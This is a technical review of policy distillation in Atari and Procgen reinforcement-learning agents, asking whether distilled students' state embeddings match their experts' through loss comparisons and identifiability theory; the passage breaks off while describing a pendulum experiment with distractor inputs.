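# Expert and student state embeddings in distilled Atari reinforcement-learning agents

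## Expert agents, student agents and their state embeddings

Policy distillation trains one neural network, the student, to copy the behaviour of another, the expert. The expert has learned to play a video game by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earned more points. The student learns without points, by supervised training to reproduce the expert's outputs for the same screens. Researchers use the method to shrink a large network or to merge several single-game experts into one student that plays all of the games.

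A well-trained student chooses much the same actions as its expert, but it may represent the game differently. Each network turns the screen into a long list of numbers, called a state embedding, before it chooses an action, and two networks could choose the same action from very different embeddings. In *Neural Distillation as a State Representation Bottleneck in Reinforcement Learning*, Guillet, Wilson and colleagues (2022) examined the embeddings of experts and students on five Atari games and three games from Procgen, a collection in which a program generates the levels. They argued that distillation works as a filter, so that the student's embedding keeps what matters for choosing actions and loses much of the rest.

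### States, actions and Q-values

A reinforcement-learning agent meets its game one time step at a time. At step $t$ it receives a state $s_t$, picks an action $a_t$, and gets back a reward $r_{t+1}$ and the next state. In Atari work the state is usually a stack of the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

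$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$.

Value-based agents learn Q-values and take the action with the highest one, apart from a small share of random actions for exploration. The best known is DQN, the deep Q-network, which by 2015 played many Atari games at human level from raw pixels. Its training rests on a consistency condition: the Q-value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state. DQN stores past steps in a memory, draws some at random, and reduces the squared gap between the two sides:

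$$\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\bigr)^2$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights being trained and $\theta^-$ for an older copy of them. Using the older copy keeps the target from shifting at every update. The expert still partly produces the target it learns from. The student's task is easier because its targets come from a network that has already been trained.

### From screen pixels to 512 numbers

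DQN's network begins with three convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture and record how strongly each patch matches. *Actor-Mimic Deep Multitask and Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, 2015) lists the filters as 32 of 8 by 8 pixels, then 64 of 4 by 4, then 64 of 3 by 3. The layers output a set of maps that preserve position, so a ball on the left of the screen activates different places from a ball on the right. A fully connected layer combines all the maps into 512 numbers, and a last layer computes one Q-value per action, for at most 18 actions.

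Those 512 numbers are the state embedding, $\phi(s)$. Nobody assigns them a meaning in advance. The last layer is linear, so each Q-value is a weighted sum of them:

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot \phi(s) + b_a$$

All the information the network uses to distinguish between actions must pass through $\phi(s)$, so this is the natural place to look for what the network has extracted from the screen.

The experts in the central study are a later kind of value-based agent. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced C51, whose network predicts a probability distribution over returns for each action, whereas DQN predicts only the mean. C51 is named after its 51 fixed return values, called atoms, which are spaced evenly from −10 to 10. For each action, the network assigns a probability $p_i$ to each atom $z_i$. The Q-value is the mean, $\sum_i z_i\,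 p_i(s,a)$. Like DQN, the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

The distribution keeps losing and surviving separate, whereas a single average would blend them into a return that never occurs. In one Space Invaders position, the three available actions that include the fire button release the laser too early and eventually lose the game. Bellemare and colleagues found that the network put a sizeable probability on a return of zero only for those three actions.

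*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined this idea with five other improvements to DQN. The resulting agent, also called Rainbow, matched DQN's best median score over 57 Atari games after 7 million frames of training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the six parts contributed unequally, and the agent performed much worse without either prioritized replay, which revisits the steps with the most left to learn, or multi-step targets, which count several real rewards before using an estimate. Guillet and colleagues trained Rainbow experts on all eight games, with DQN's layers and C51's outputs. The experts' embeddings are therefore also vectors of 512 numbers, but the network uses each one to predict a whole distribution for every action.

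### Three losses for copying an expert

An expert's output offers more than one thing to copy. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, let trained DQN experts play, recorded the vector of Q-values $q_i^E$ for every state $s_i$, and compared three losses. The negative log likelihood keeps only the expert's best action, $a_i^*$, and raises the probability that the student gives it:

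$$L_{\text{NLL}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_S(a_i^* \mid s_i)$$

The squared error asks the student for the Q-values themselves:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_i \lVert q_i^E - q_i^S \rVert^2$$

The last loss first turns the expert's Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature $\tau$. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution lies from another, between those probabilities and the student's:

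$$p_i(a) = \frac{e^{q_i^E(a)/\tau}}{\sum_{b} e^{q_i^E(b)/\tau}}, \qquad L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_i \sum_a p_i(a)\,\ln\frac{p_i(a)}{\pi_S(a \mid s_i)}$$

The choice of loss matters when actions have nearly equal Q-values. Suppose the expert gives three actions Q-values of 1.02, 1.00 and 0.95. A student that swaps the first two has a squared error of only 0.0008 but picks the wrong action. Near-ties are common in Atari because, at 15 decisions a second, one action seldom changes the long-run return by much. The log likelihood instead treats the expert's first choice as the only right answer, even when the runner-up is nearly as good, so it can amplify noise in the expert's estimates.

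The temperature sits between these extremes. When distilling image classifiers, engineers usually raise it, because a classifier's outputs are sharply peaked and softening them reveals the relative probabilities of the less likely classes. Q-values need a low temperature instead. At $\tau = 1$ the three actions above get nearly equal probabilities of 34, 34 and 32 per cent. At $\tau = 0.01$ they get 88, 12 and less than 0.1 per cent, which clearly favours the best action but still preserves information about the close second. Rusu and colleagues chose 0.01 after trying 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

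The softmax also discards the overall level of the Q-values in a state, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. The KL loss therefore trains the student only on how the actions compare, not on how good the state is overall.

The 2015 scores are of historical interest now, but they show how much the loss alone can matter. The expert and students had the same architecture.

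| Network | Breakout | Share of expert's score | Pong | Share of expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN expert | 303.9 | – | 16.2 | – |
| Student, squared error | 102.9 | 34% | 15.3 | 94% |
| Student, log likelihood | 235.9 | 78% | 15.4 | 95% |
| Student, KL with $\tau = 0.01$ | 287.8 | 95% | 16.3 | 101% |

Each game started from positions that human players had reached, so that a network could not replay a memorised sequence. The Breakout gap is large. Training reduced the squared error, but the student still played badly, so a failure of optimisation does not explain the gap. The Pong scores are too close to rank the losses, since the expert was near the game's maximum score.

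Rusu and colleagues also distilled single experts into narrower students, with 256, 128 and 64 units in the last hidden layer where the expert had 512. The 128-unit student had a fifteenth of the expert's parameters and averaged 101.7 per cent of its score over ten games. In seven of the ten it beat the expert or came within two per cent. The students did badly on Space Invaders, where they scored 79, 49 and 21 per cent of the expert's score as they shrank. The 128-unit student's embedding cannot copy the expert's 512 numbers entry by entry, yet the student played about as well in most games, so a matching score is weak evidence of a matching embedding.

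### Who plays during training

In those experiments, only the expert played, for 500 hours per student, with 5 per cent of its actions chosen at random for variety. This expert-driven training has a known weakness: when the student makes a small mistake and reaches a state that the expert never visits, it has no training there and makes a larger mistake.

Parisotto and colleagues instead had the student choose the actions, while the expert only supplied target probabilities for the states that came up. For a simplified linear model, they derived a bound on how far the student falls behind the expert. This bound grows in proportion to the number of steps played. When the expert chooses the actions, the bound grows with the square of that number, because a mistake can happen at any step and then spoil all the remaining steps.

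Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Policy Distillation*, compared student-driven and expert-driven training on a thousand random 20-by-20 grid mazes. Student-driven training needed about a third as many steps to recover the expert's full performance. Expert-driven training did better only on agreement with the expert along the expert's own paths. The advantage of student-driven training shrank as the experts acted more randomly, presumably because such experts visit many more states.

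The student's weights now influence which states appear, and Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the usual student-driven update is not the gradient of any loss function. The update still converges in simple tabular cases, but it can cycle forever once it includes the game's own rewards, as they showed with a small example.

A more recent method puts the rewards back regardless and keeps the updates small. Spigler (2025), in *Proximal Policy Distillation*, started from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The student plays, and training maximises

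$$L_{\text{PPO}} - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_E \,\Vert\, \pi_S)$$

where $L_{\text{PPO}}$ rewards actions that earned more than expected and $\lambda$ sets the weight of imitation. (The full formula has a clipping factor on the second term.) The experts here were PPO agents, which output action probabilities directly, so the problem of sharpening Q-values does not arise.

Spigler compared this method with plain expert-driven and plain student-driven distillation, over five random seeds. On 11 Atari games, students the same size as the expert reached 1.00 times its score with expert-driven data, 1.07 with student-driven data and 1.08 with the new method. The last two are within each other's error margins, so on Atari the gain seems to come from letting the student play, and the reward adds little. On held-out levels of four Procgen games, which were not used to train either network, the ratios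 were 0.84, 0.88 and 1.03 in the same order, and the reward accounted for most of the gain. Among the games also in the central study's list, Pong and CoinRun best show the contrast. In Pong, all three methods came within one per cent of the expert's score. In CoinRun, the expert scored 6.28 on held-out levels and the students scored 5.06, 5.55 and 6.36.

The training curves in those experiments are also easy to misread. The expert-driven student's curve climbs to the expert's level almost at once, but it shows scores from games the expert is playing. When the student takes over, the score drops. Comparisons of embeddings can be misread in the same way, because agreement on states from the expert's play doesn't show whether the embeddings agree on states the student reaches by itself.

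The reward in Spigler's method makes it harder to tell what imitation alone teaches. In one test, Spigler added random noise to the experts' weights, which cut their Atari scores to about a third. Larger students that learned from these damaged experts reached 0.46 of the original score with plain student-driven imitation and 0.64 with the reward added. The students trained with the reward had evidently learned something from the game that the experts could not supply, so their embeddings would reflect both sources. Guillet and colleagues used student-driven data without the reward. Their student plays one episode of a game while that game's expert labels the states. The student then updates its weights on samples from that episode and moves on to the next game.

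### A loss on the features

The losses so far touch only a network's outputs. Parisotto and colleagues added one that reaches the embedding. Their student, the Actor-Mimic network, learns from several experts, and for each expert $E$ the first part of its loss is the cross-entropy between the two policies:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_a \pi_E(a \mid s)\,\log \pi_S(a \mid s)$$

This differs from the KL divergence by a quantity that depends on the expert alone, so it pushes the student's weights in the same direction. The temperature was 1 throughout, with none of the sharpening that Rusu and colleagues had found necessary. The second part is feature regression:

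$$L_{\text{feature}} = \lVert f(h_S(s)) - h_E(s) \rVert^2, \qquad L = L_{\text{policy}} + \beta\, L_{\text{feature}}$$

Here $h_S(s)$ and $h_E(s)$ are the activations of the student and expert in the last hidden layer. The function $f$ is an adaptation layer, a small extra network that learns alongside the student and translates the student's features into the expert's. Each expert has its own $f$. In the experiments that used this term, $f$ was a linear map and $\beta$ was 0.01. The student there needed an adaptation layer because it had 2,048 features and each expert had 512. Even if the sizes matched, there would be no reason for a feature in one network to correspond to the feature with the same number in the other.

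The feature loss requires only that the expert's features be predictable from the student's, not the reverse. This is much weaker than what Parisotto and colleagues described when they likened the policy loss to a teacher who tells a student how to act, and the feature loss to one who explains why, so that the student will "mimic expert's thinking process". A student that has the expert's 512 numbers in scrambled order has a feature loss of zero, because $f$ can unscramble them. So does a student that has those 512 numbers and 1,536 unrelated ones, because $f$ can ignore the unrelated ones. But the unrelated numbers could dominate the distances between states, so two screens that are close together in the expert's embedding might be far apart in the student's.

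The feature term's main practical benefit was faster learning of some new games. Guillet and colleagues kept it for their eight visual games but moved it down a layer, from the 512-number embedding to the output of the last convolutional layer, to encourage structured maps of the screen, which they expected to generalise better. Because their student learns from this term as well as from the expert's outputs, some of its resemblance to the expert may come from the term. However, the term does not directly constrain the embedding, which is one layer further up.

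### Many games or many levels

Merging several experts into one student means something different in Atari and in Procgen. Guillet and colleagues point out that two Atari games share no screens and have unrelated rules and rewards. Some visual skills might still carry over, since Breakout, Pong and VideoPinball all require the player to follow a ball, and SpaceInvaders and Carnival look alike. But the student can always tell from the screen which game it is playing, so in principle it can keep five separate policies if its network is large enough. When Rusu and colleagues merged ten Atari experts into one network four times the usual size, it kept 99.6 per cent of the expert's score in Pong but only 32 per cent in Space Invaders.

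*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduces Procgen, a collection of 16 games. Within each game, a program varies the levels by deciding the layout, the graphics, and where and when enemies appear. All 16 games use 64-by-64-pixel colour images and the same 15 actions. The oldest is CoinRun, a platform game of running, jumping and avoiding enemies. Cobbe and colleagues built the collection because an Atari agent meets nearly identical states again and again, so it may earn a high score by memorising a route.

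Cobbe and colleagues investigated this doubt by training agents on Procgen levels in one fixed sequence, roughly as Atari games present theirs. The agents became competent on the first several levels, but testing them on random levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even agents trained on random levels sometimes needed as many as 10,000 of them before they played new levels as well as familiar ones.

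Guillet and colleagues trained a separate expert on each of 50 levels of each Procgen game. An expert trained on only one level can succeed by reacting to background details that are useless anywhere else. The student has to reproduce all 50 experts with a single set of weights, so a cue that works across levels is more useful to it than 50 level-specific ones. If its embedding differs from theirs, a shift towards shared cues is one plausible reason. A difference is harder to interpret in Atari, where the expert has 512 numbers to represent one game and the student has to represent five games with the same 512.

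## Whether matching the expert's actions fixes the student's embedding

Even if the student matches the expert's action probabilities exactly in every state, its embedding can still differ from the expert's in almost every direction, because the embedding has 512 dimensions and the policy has only 18 action probabilities.

### How many directions a policy fixes

The student's policy is a softmax over action scores, and each score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $w_a \cdot \phi(s) + b_a$. Pick any action $a_0$ as a reference. In the ratio of two action probabilities the softmax's denominator cancels, which leaves

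$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a_0\mid s)} = (w_a - w_{a_0})\cdot\phi(s) + (b_a - b_{a_0})$$

A second network with the same policy must have the same value on the left side of the equation, even if its weights and features differ. Each action except the reference has one such equation, and together these equations determine the whole policy. Equal policies therefore fix at most $|A|-1$ weighted sums of the embedding's features, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With 18 Atari actions, this fixes at most 17 directions in the 512-dimensional embedding and leaves at least 495 free. With CoinRun's 15 actions, it fixes at most 14 and leaves at least 498 free. Breakout needs only four actions, which fix at most three directions.

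To see what "free" means, stack the weight differences into a matrix $D$ with 17 rows and 512 columns. The vectors $v$ with $Dv = 0$ fill a space of 495 dimensions. Adding such a vector to the embedding, even a different one in every state, changes no action probability:

$$D\,(\phi(s) + v(s)) = D\,\phi(s)$$

So $v(s)$ could encode the score, the colour of the background or nothing. DQN's hidden layer outputs no negative numbers, which limits some of these additions but doesn't change the number of directions. The squared distance between two states is the sum of a part along the 17 directions and a part along the other 495. If the second part is large, it determines which states are neighbours, and a plot of the embedding can become unrecognisable even though the agent plays the same way.

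Training one student on several games hardly helps. Rusu and colleagues gave their multi-game student a separate output layer for each game, because the games have different action sets. Five such layers with 18 actions each could fix 85 directions in total, but each layer acts only on its own game's screens, so the limit on a Pong screen is still 17.

The experts in the central study are C51 agents, whose Q-values are averages over predicted return distributions, so the expert's 17 numbers are nonlinear functions of its embedding rather than weighted sums. This does not change the count, because the loss that Guillet and colleagues give for the visual games compares action probabilities. A student that copied the full return distributions would have to match 50 independent numbers per action, since each action's 51 probabilities must sum to one. For 18 actions, that makes 900 numbers, more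 than the embedding has dimensions.

### When equal outputs do fix the embedding

Language models have the opposite proportions, with far more possible outputs than features, and for them equal outputs pin the embedding down almost entirely. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, state the result for any model of the form

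$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, with $M$ features, and $g(y)$ is the output vector of label $y$. For a game agent, the labels are the actions and the output vectors are the weights $w_a$.

The theorem, known as linear identifiability, assumes a diversity condition. There must be $M+1$ labels for which subtracting the first output vector from the others gives $M$ linearly independent vectors. The same must hold for the embeddings of some $M+1$ inputs. This means that neither the output vectors nor the embeddings can all lie in a smaller subspace. If two models have the same embedding dimension $M$, at least one meets the condition, and both give the same probabilities for all inputs and labels, then $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$.

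The proof starts from the same log ratios as the count above. Put the $M$ differences of output vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $L$, and do the same with $L'$ for the second model. Equal probabilities give

$$L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$$

Diversity makes $L$ square and invertible, so one can solve for $f(x)$ and read off $A = L^{-\top}L'^\top$. The diverse inputs guarantee that $A$ is also invertible. GPT-2, an early language model, easily satisfies the condition because it has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand features. An Atari agent with 512 features would need at least 513 actions. With 18 actions, $L$ has only 17 columns and no inverse, so the proof stops at the equation above, which only restates the 17 readings.

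*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows how the embeddings of two models with the same outputs are related, without assuming diversity or equal embedding sizes. In each model, only part of the embedding affects the products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ that determine the probabilities. These parts have the same dimension in both models, and an invertible linear map connects them. The remaining components may differ freely. Marconato and colleagues call the shared dimension the model's effective complexity, and for a policy over 18 actions it cannot exceed 17, however wide the layer. That fits the success of Rusu and colleagues' narrow students. Even the 64-unit network had several times the width it needed to express the policy, although it also had to compute the right values from the screen.

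A linear map that converts one embedding exactly into the other can still stretch one direction and shrink another. The same state may therefore have different nearest neighbours in the two embeddings, even though a linear classifier does equally well on both.

### Nearly equal outputs

Trained students match their experts only approximately. Nielsen and colleagues proved that a close match in outputs, as measured by KL divergence, does not guarantee a close match in embeddings. Their theorem covers models with at least $M+1$ labels, where an exact match in outputs could determine the embedding.

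In a two-dimensional example of the construction, a model has four labels whose output vectors point east, north, west and south, all with the same length $\rho$. The most likely label for an input is the one whose vector is closest in angle to the input's embedding.

A second model swaps two of the first model's output vectors, so the label that had the west vector gets the south one and vice versa. The embeddings of inputs that belong to those two labels rotate by a quarter turn, each set in the same direction as its label's vector. All other embeddings stay where they were. Every input's embedding therefore makes the same angle with its best label's vector as before.

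Next, lengthen the output vectors in both models. For an input with embedding length $c$, the best label $j$ has probability

$$p(y_j\mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{\ell\neq j} e^{\,c\rho(\cos\theta_\ell-\cos\theta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_\ell$ is the angle between the embedding and the output vector of label $\ell$. Since $\cos\theta_j$ is the largest cosine, every exponent is negative, and the probability approaches 1 as $\rho$ grows. This happens in both models.

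The KL divergence is a sum over labels of $p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p'(y)}$. For the best label, the term approaches $1\cdot\log 1 = 0$. For the other labels, the logarithm may grow, but at most in proportion to $\rho$, while $p(y)$ shrinks exponentially, so these terms also go to zero. The divergence therefore goes to zero even though the embeddings have not changed since the swap.

No linear map can undo the swap. In the first model, the embeddings of inputs labelled north and inputs originally labelled west converge on a single point as the inputs approach the north-west diagonal. In the second model, the north embeddings still approach the north-west, but the originally west embeddings have turned and approach the south-west. A linear map is continuous, so it cannot send that single point to both limits.

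Nielsen and colleagues also simulated such pairs of models. When they raised the length of the output vectors from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which equals 1 when an invertible linear map connects them, never exceeded 0.001.

A similar swap also occurs in ordinary training. The same researchers repeatedly trained image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of 0.55. This shows that equally good classifiers can arrange their classes differently. It doesn't show that classifiers with nearly identical outputs do so, because the KL divergence between these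 two was about 1.1, which is not small. Each cluster can also have only a few neighbours in two dimensions, which may make swaps more common than they would be in 512.

### Whether sharpened targets invite the problem

None of those models played games, so what follows is an inference. At a temperature of 0.01, Rusu and colleagues' softmax turns a Q-value gap of 0.1 into odds of about 22,000 to 1. When one action is clearly best, the target is therefore nearly deterministic, as in the construction. Rusu and colleagues divided only the expert's Q-values by the temperature, not the student's scores. To match the targets, the student needs score gaps a hundred times as large as the expert's Q-value gaps, and longer output vectors are one way to get them. *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025) applies this distillation recipe to agents that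 manage mobile networks.

When the top two actions are nearly tied, the second keeps a noticeable share of the probability, and a student that rearranged its output vectors would get the second action wrong in many of these states. Distillation therefore probably falls into the problematic regime in the decisive states and stays out of it in many others.

With 18 actions, these agents have too few labels to meet the theorem's requirement of $M+1$ across the full 512-dimensional embedding, but the requirement can hold within the part that affects the policy, which has at most 17 dimensions. If it does, a small KL divergence still leaves the other 495 directions free and doesn't fully constrain those 17.

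### Gauges of closeness that do carry over

The trouble with KL divergence is that it weights each error by the label's probability. A change from one in a million to one in a billion hardly registers, although it requires a large change in the score. Nielsen and colleagues therefore proposed a distance based on log probabilities, the log-likelihood variance distance. They showed that for any two diverse models

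$$f(x) = \tilde{A} f'(x) + h(x)$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is a matrix and the error $h(x)$ depends only on how the two models' log ratios differ, after one divides each ratio by its spread across inputs. If that difference is the same for every input, the embeddings match up to a linear map and a constant shift. The new distance mainly measures how much the difference varies, across inputs and across labels.

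When the distance is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most $2M\epsilon$ after they are aligned using the output vectors. For the simulated pairs with swapped vectors, the distance stayed near 1.32 while the KL divergence fell sharply, so the distance does detect the problem. But the bound is loose. With two features, it is informative only for distances below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 models were not close enough for it to apply.

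Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced it with something simpler: the average squared difference between the two models' scores, after one centres the scores so that they sum to zero for each input. If this squared distance is $d^2$, the mean canonical correlation is at least

$$1 - \frac{d^2}{M\mu_M}$$

where $\mu_M$ measures how much the first model's scores vary across inputs in the weakest of their $M$ main directions. A direction in which the scores barely vary weakens the guarantee.

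They also asked how far a small KL divergence limits this distance. If no label in either model ever has a probability below $p_{\min}$, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\ln p_{\min})^2}{p_{\min}}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With 18 actions, $p_{\min}$ is at most 1/18, so the factor in front is at least about 600. If the least likely action has a probability of one in a thousand, the factor is about 190,000. Sharpened targets often contain much smaller probabilities.

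The difference also appeared in training. Nielsen and colleagues distilled classifiers on three datasets, using five original networks per dataset. From each original, they trained five students to minimise the KL divergence and five to minimise the squared score distance.

| Dataset | Student's loss | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points, 7 labels, 2 features | KL | 99.9% | 0.58 |
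| | Squared score distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, 100 labels, 50 features | KL | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| | Squared score distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |
| Bird images, 33 labels, 10 features | KL | 93% | 0.42 |
| | Squared score distance | 92% | 0.99 |

For the bird images, the original networks had also learned to represent attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could read these attributes from their embeddings with 92 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was 72 per cent on the other students' embeddings but only 6 per cent on the KL students', where guessing gives 3 per cent. The KL students were slightly better at naming the bird, but their embeddings kept almost none of the other information that the researchers tested for.

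This is awkward for policy distillation, because the second loss is closely related to squared error on the Q-values, which produced Rusu and colleagues' weakest Breakout student. Squared error fixes one more reading than matching a policy does, since it also copies the overall level of the Q-values. The loss that trained the best-playing student is therefore of the kind that constrains the embedding least. Nielsen and colleagues describe a similar trade-off, in which copying the scores of unlikely labels preserves the original model's structure if those scores are meaningful but otherwise copies noise.

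Their guarantees also assume more labels than an Atari agent has actions. With 18 actions, a close match in scores would constrain only the 17 readings, leaving the embedding's other directions as free as before. Extending the theory to models with few labels is still an open problem.

### What noise in the weights rules out

The count shows which embeddings are possible, but training might still favour a few of them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this in a two-layer linear network, $\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The hidden vector $h = W_1x$ serves as the embedding. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves every output unchanged, so infinitely many pairs of weights achieve the best possible fit.

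They divided these versions into four families by what else the weights minimise, and asked how far each family determines the similarity matrix, which gives how similar the hidden vectors are for every pair of inputs. In the table below, $X$ holds all the training inputs.

| Family of solutions | What it minimises besides the training error | Possible similarity matrices |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost any |
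| Least-squares | $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, the size of the overall map | Almost any |
| Minimum representation norm | $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Exactly one |
| Minimum weight norm | $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Exactly one |

In one example, the network learns the positions of items in a family tree of categories. Braun and colleagues found a general solution whose hidden vectors form the outline of an elephant, while every output is still correct. Within the minimum-representation-norm and minimum-weight-norm families, solutions differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden vectors, which leave the similarity matrix unchanged. The minimum-representation-norm matrix follows the tree, with close relatives more alike. The minimum-weight-norm matrix depends on both the tree and the statistics of the inputs, so the two matrices generally differ.

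Robustness to noise might lead a network to one of the constrained families, depending on where the noise is. A network with one weight in each layer shows this. If its task is to output its input $x$, then $w_2w_1 = 1$, and two possible solutions are $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 10$, $w_2 = 0.1$. Noise in the input is multiplied by $w_2w_1$, so it affects both solutions equally. Small noise $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ in the weights changes the output by about $(w_2\xi_1 + w_1\xi_2)x$, so the expected squared error grows with $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first solution and about 100 for the second.

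The same holds for matrices. Input noise adds an error proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$, which depends only on the overall map and not on how it is split between the two layers. The least-squares family minimises this error and allows almost any similarity matrix. Suitably scaled parameter noise adds an error that grows with $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$, which only the minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise. Without noise, the output weights can exactly cancel large hidden activations that serve no purpose, but noise in those weights disrupts the cancellation. Good performance on new data does not restrict the hidden layer either, since Braun and colleagues showed that the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset still include arbitrary hidden representations.

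Networks with nonlinear layers can also produce the same outputs from different hidden activations. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same. In a separate test, they enlarged or rescaled hidden layers in ways that leave the outputs exactly unchanged. Rescaling units, adding useless units and duplicating units all made the networks more fragile under weight noise, though duplication did so less because the noise in the duplicates partly averages out. None of these changes made the networks more fragile under input noise.

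For a distilled student, the result suggests that the training procedure matters as much as the target. A penalty on large weights would favour the constrained families. Updates on small random batches disturb the weights at every step and may have a mild effect of the same kind, but the analysis covers only finished solutions, not which one training reaches. In the unconstrained families, similarity matrices can change while the function stays fixed, so a low score on a measure such as CKA, which compares these matrices, does not show that two networks compute different functions.

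### Information about the action and about the screen

The results so far are about geometry, whereas *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) defines similarity by the information an embedding contains. Two embeddings are functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the task's answer that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same is true of information about the input itself.

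Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for every task whose answer is a function of the input, but the converse does not hold. More generally, similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. For a game agent, the screen determines the return distributions, which determine the Q-values, which determine the policy, which determines the best action. A student that matches its expert at one of these levels also matches it at every later level, but not necessarily at earlier ones. For example, a student trained to match the expert's policy may well treat a nearly won position and a nearly lost one alike if the same action is best in both, even though the expert's Q-values differ greatly.

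In practice, the information that can be extracted from an embedding also depends on the predictor used. An embedding may encode a ball's position in a form that a linear classifier cannot recover. Almudévar and Ortega therefore restrict the predictors to a family, such as all linear predictors. They define the usable information as the lowest prediction loss that the family can achieve without the embedding, minus the lowest it can achieve with it. Two embeddings may differ for linear predictors but be equivalent for more flexible ones.

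Stitching is one way to test functional similarity. A small trained map feeds one network's embedding into the other network's output layer, and the researcher checks whether performance drops. Almudévar and Ortega prove that testing both directions is necessary. The input of a network layer can always be stitched to its output, because the layer itself is the map, but the reverse usually fails because the layer has discarded information. Feature regression covers only the direction from the student to the expert.

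### What brings embeddings together in practice

These results concern what could happen, but independently trained networks are often more alike than the theory requires. Greater width seems to make them more alike. Nielsen and colleagues trained small classifiers with hidden layers of 16 to 256 units on points in a plane, using twenty random starts per width, and kept those with over 90 per cent accuracy. The wider networks had outputs that were closer under the log-likelihood variance distance, and their embeddings were more similar and varied less between runs. The embeddings had only two features and the tasks had at least four labels, so this is only weak evidence about the directions in which a game agent's embedding can vary without changing its policy.

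Nielsen and colleagues note that their bounds guarantee little for networks trained with cross-entropy, the loss closest to KL divergence, yet other researchers have observed linear similarity between such networks. They suggest that the first phase of learning may also steer networks towards similar solutions. They also point to evidence that different models agree more on which inputs are near neighbours than on linear measures, so whether the student's embedding matches the expert's may depend on the kind of similarity measured.

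The students in the central study share some of these influences with their experts. They see screens from the same games and have the same layers, including convolutional filters that make some features of a screen much easier to compute than others. But Guillet and colleagues start each student from fresh random weights, so a given unit need not match its counterpart in the expert, and they list no weight penalty among their training settings.

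Feature regression may make the student's embedding resemble the expert's more closely, because it rewards the student for keeping information that the policy does not need. However, the fully connected layer can still discard that information before it reaches the embedding.

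## A controlled test on a pendulum with misleading inputs

Nobody can list in advance which information an embedding of a game screen should keep, so Guillet and colleagues began with a small task in which they had chosen the useful inputs themselves. The agent has to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there by applying a torque of −2, 0 or 2. Three numbers describe the state completely: $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and the angular velocity $\dot\theta$.

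The task reproduces observational overfitting, the reliance on cues that work only in the training levels. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog. An agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the target score on the training levels. Agents trained with only the scoreboard blacked out scored about 10 per cent higher on unseen levels.

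### Thirty inputs, three of them needed

Guillet and colleagues padded the three numbers to 30 and made "levels" that differ only in the padding, with the same physics and rewards.

| Inputs | Content | From one level to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$, $\dot\theta$ | Same |
| 4–13 | Ten exact mixtures of inputs 1–3 | New mixing weights |
| 14–23 | Ten mixtures of inputs 1–3, plus noise with standard deviation 0.05 | Same mixing weights |
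| 24–26 | Copies of three randomly chosen earlier inputs | New choice of inputs |
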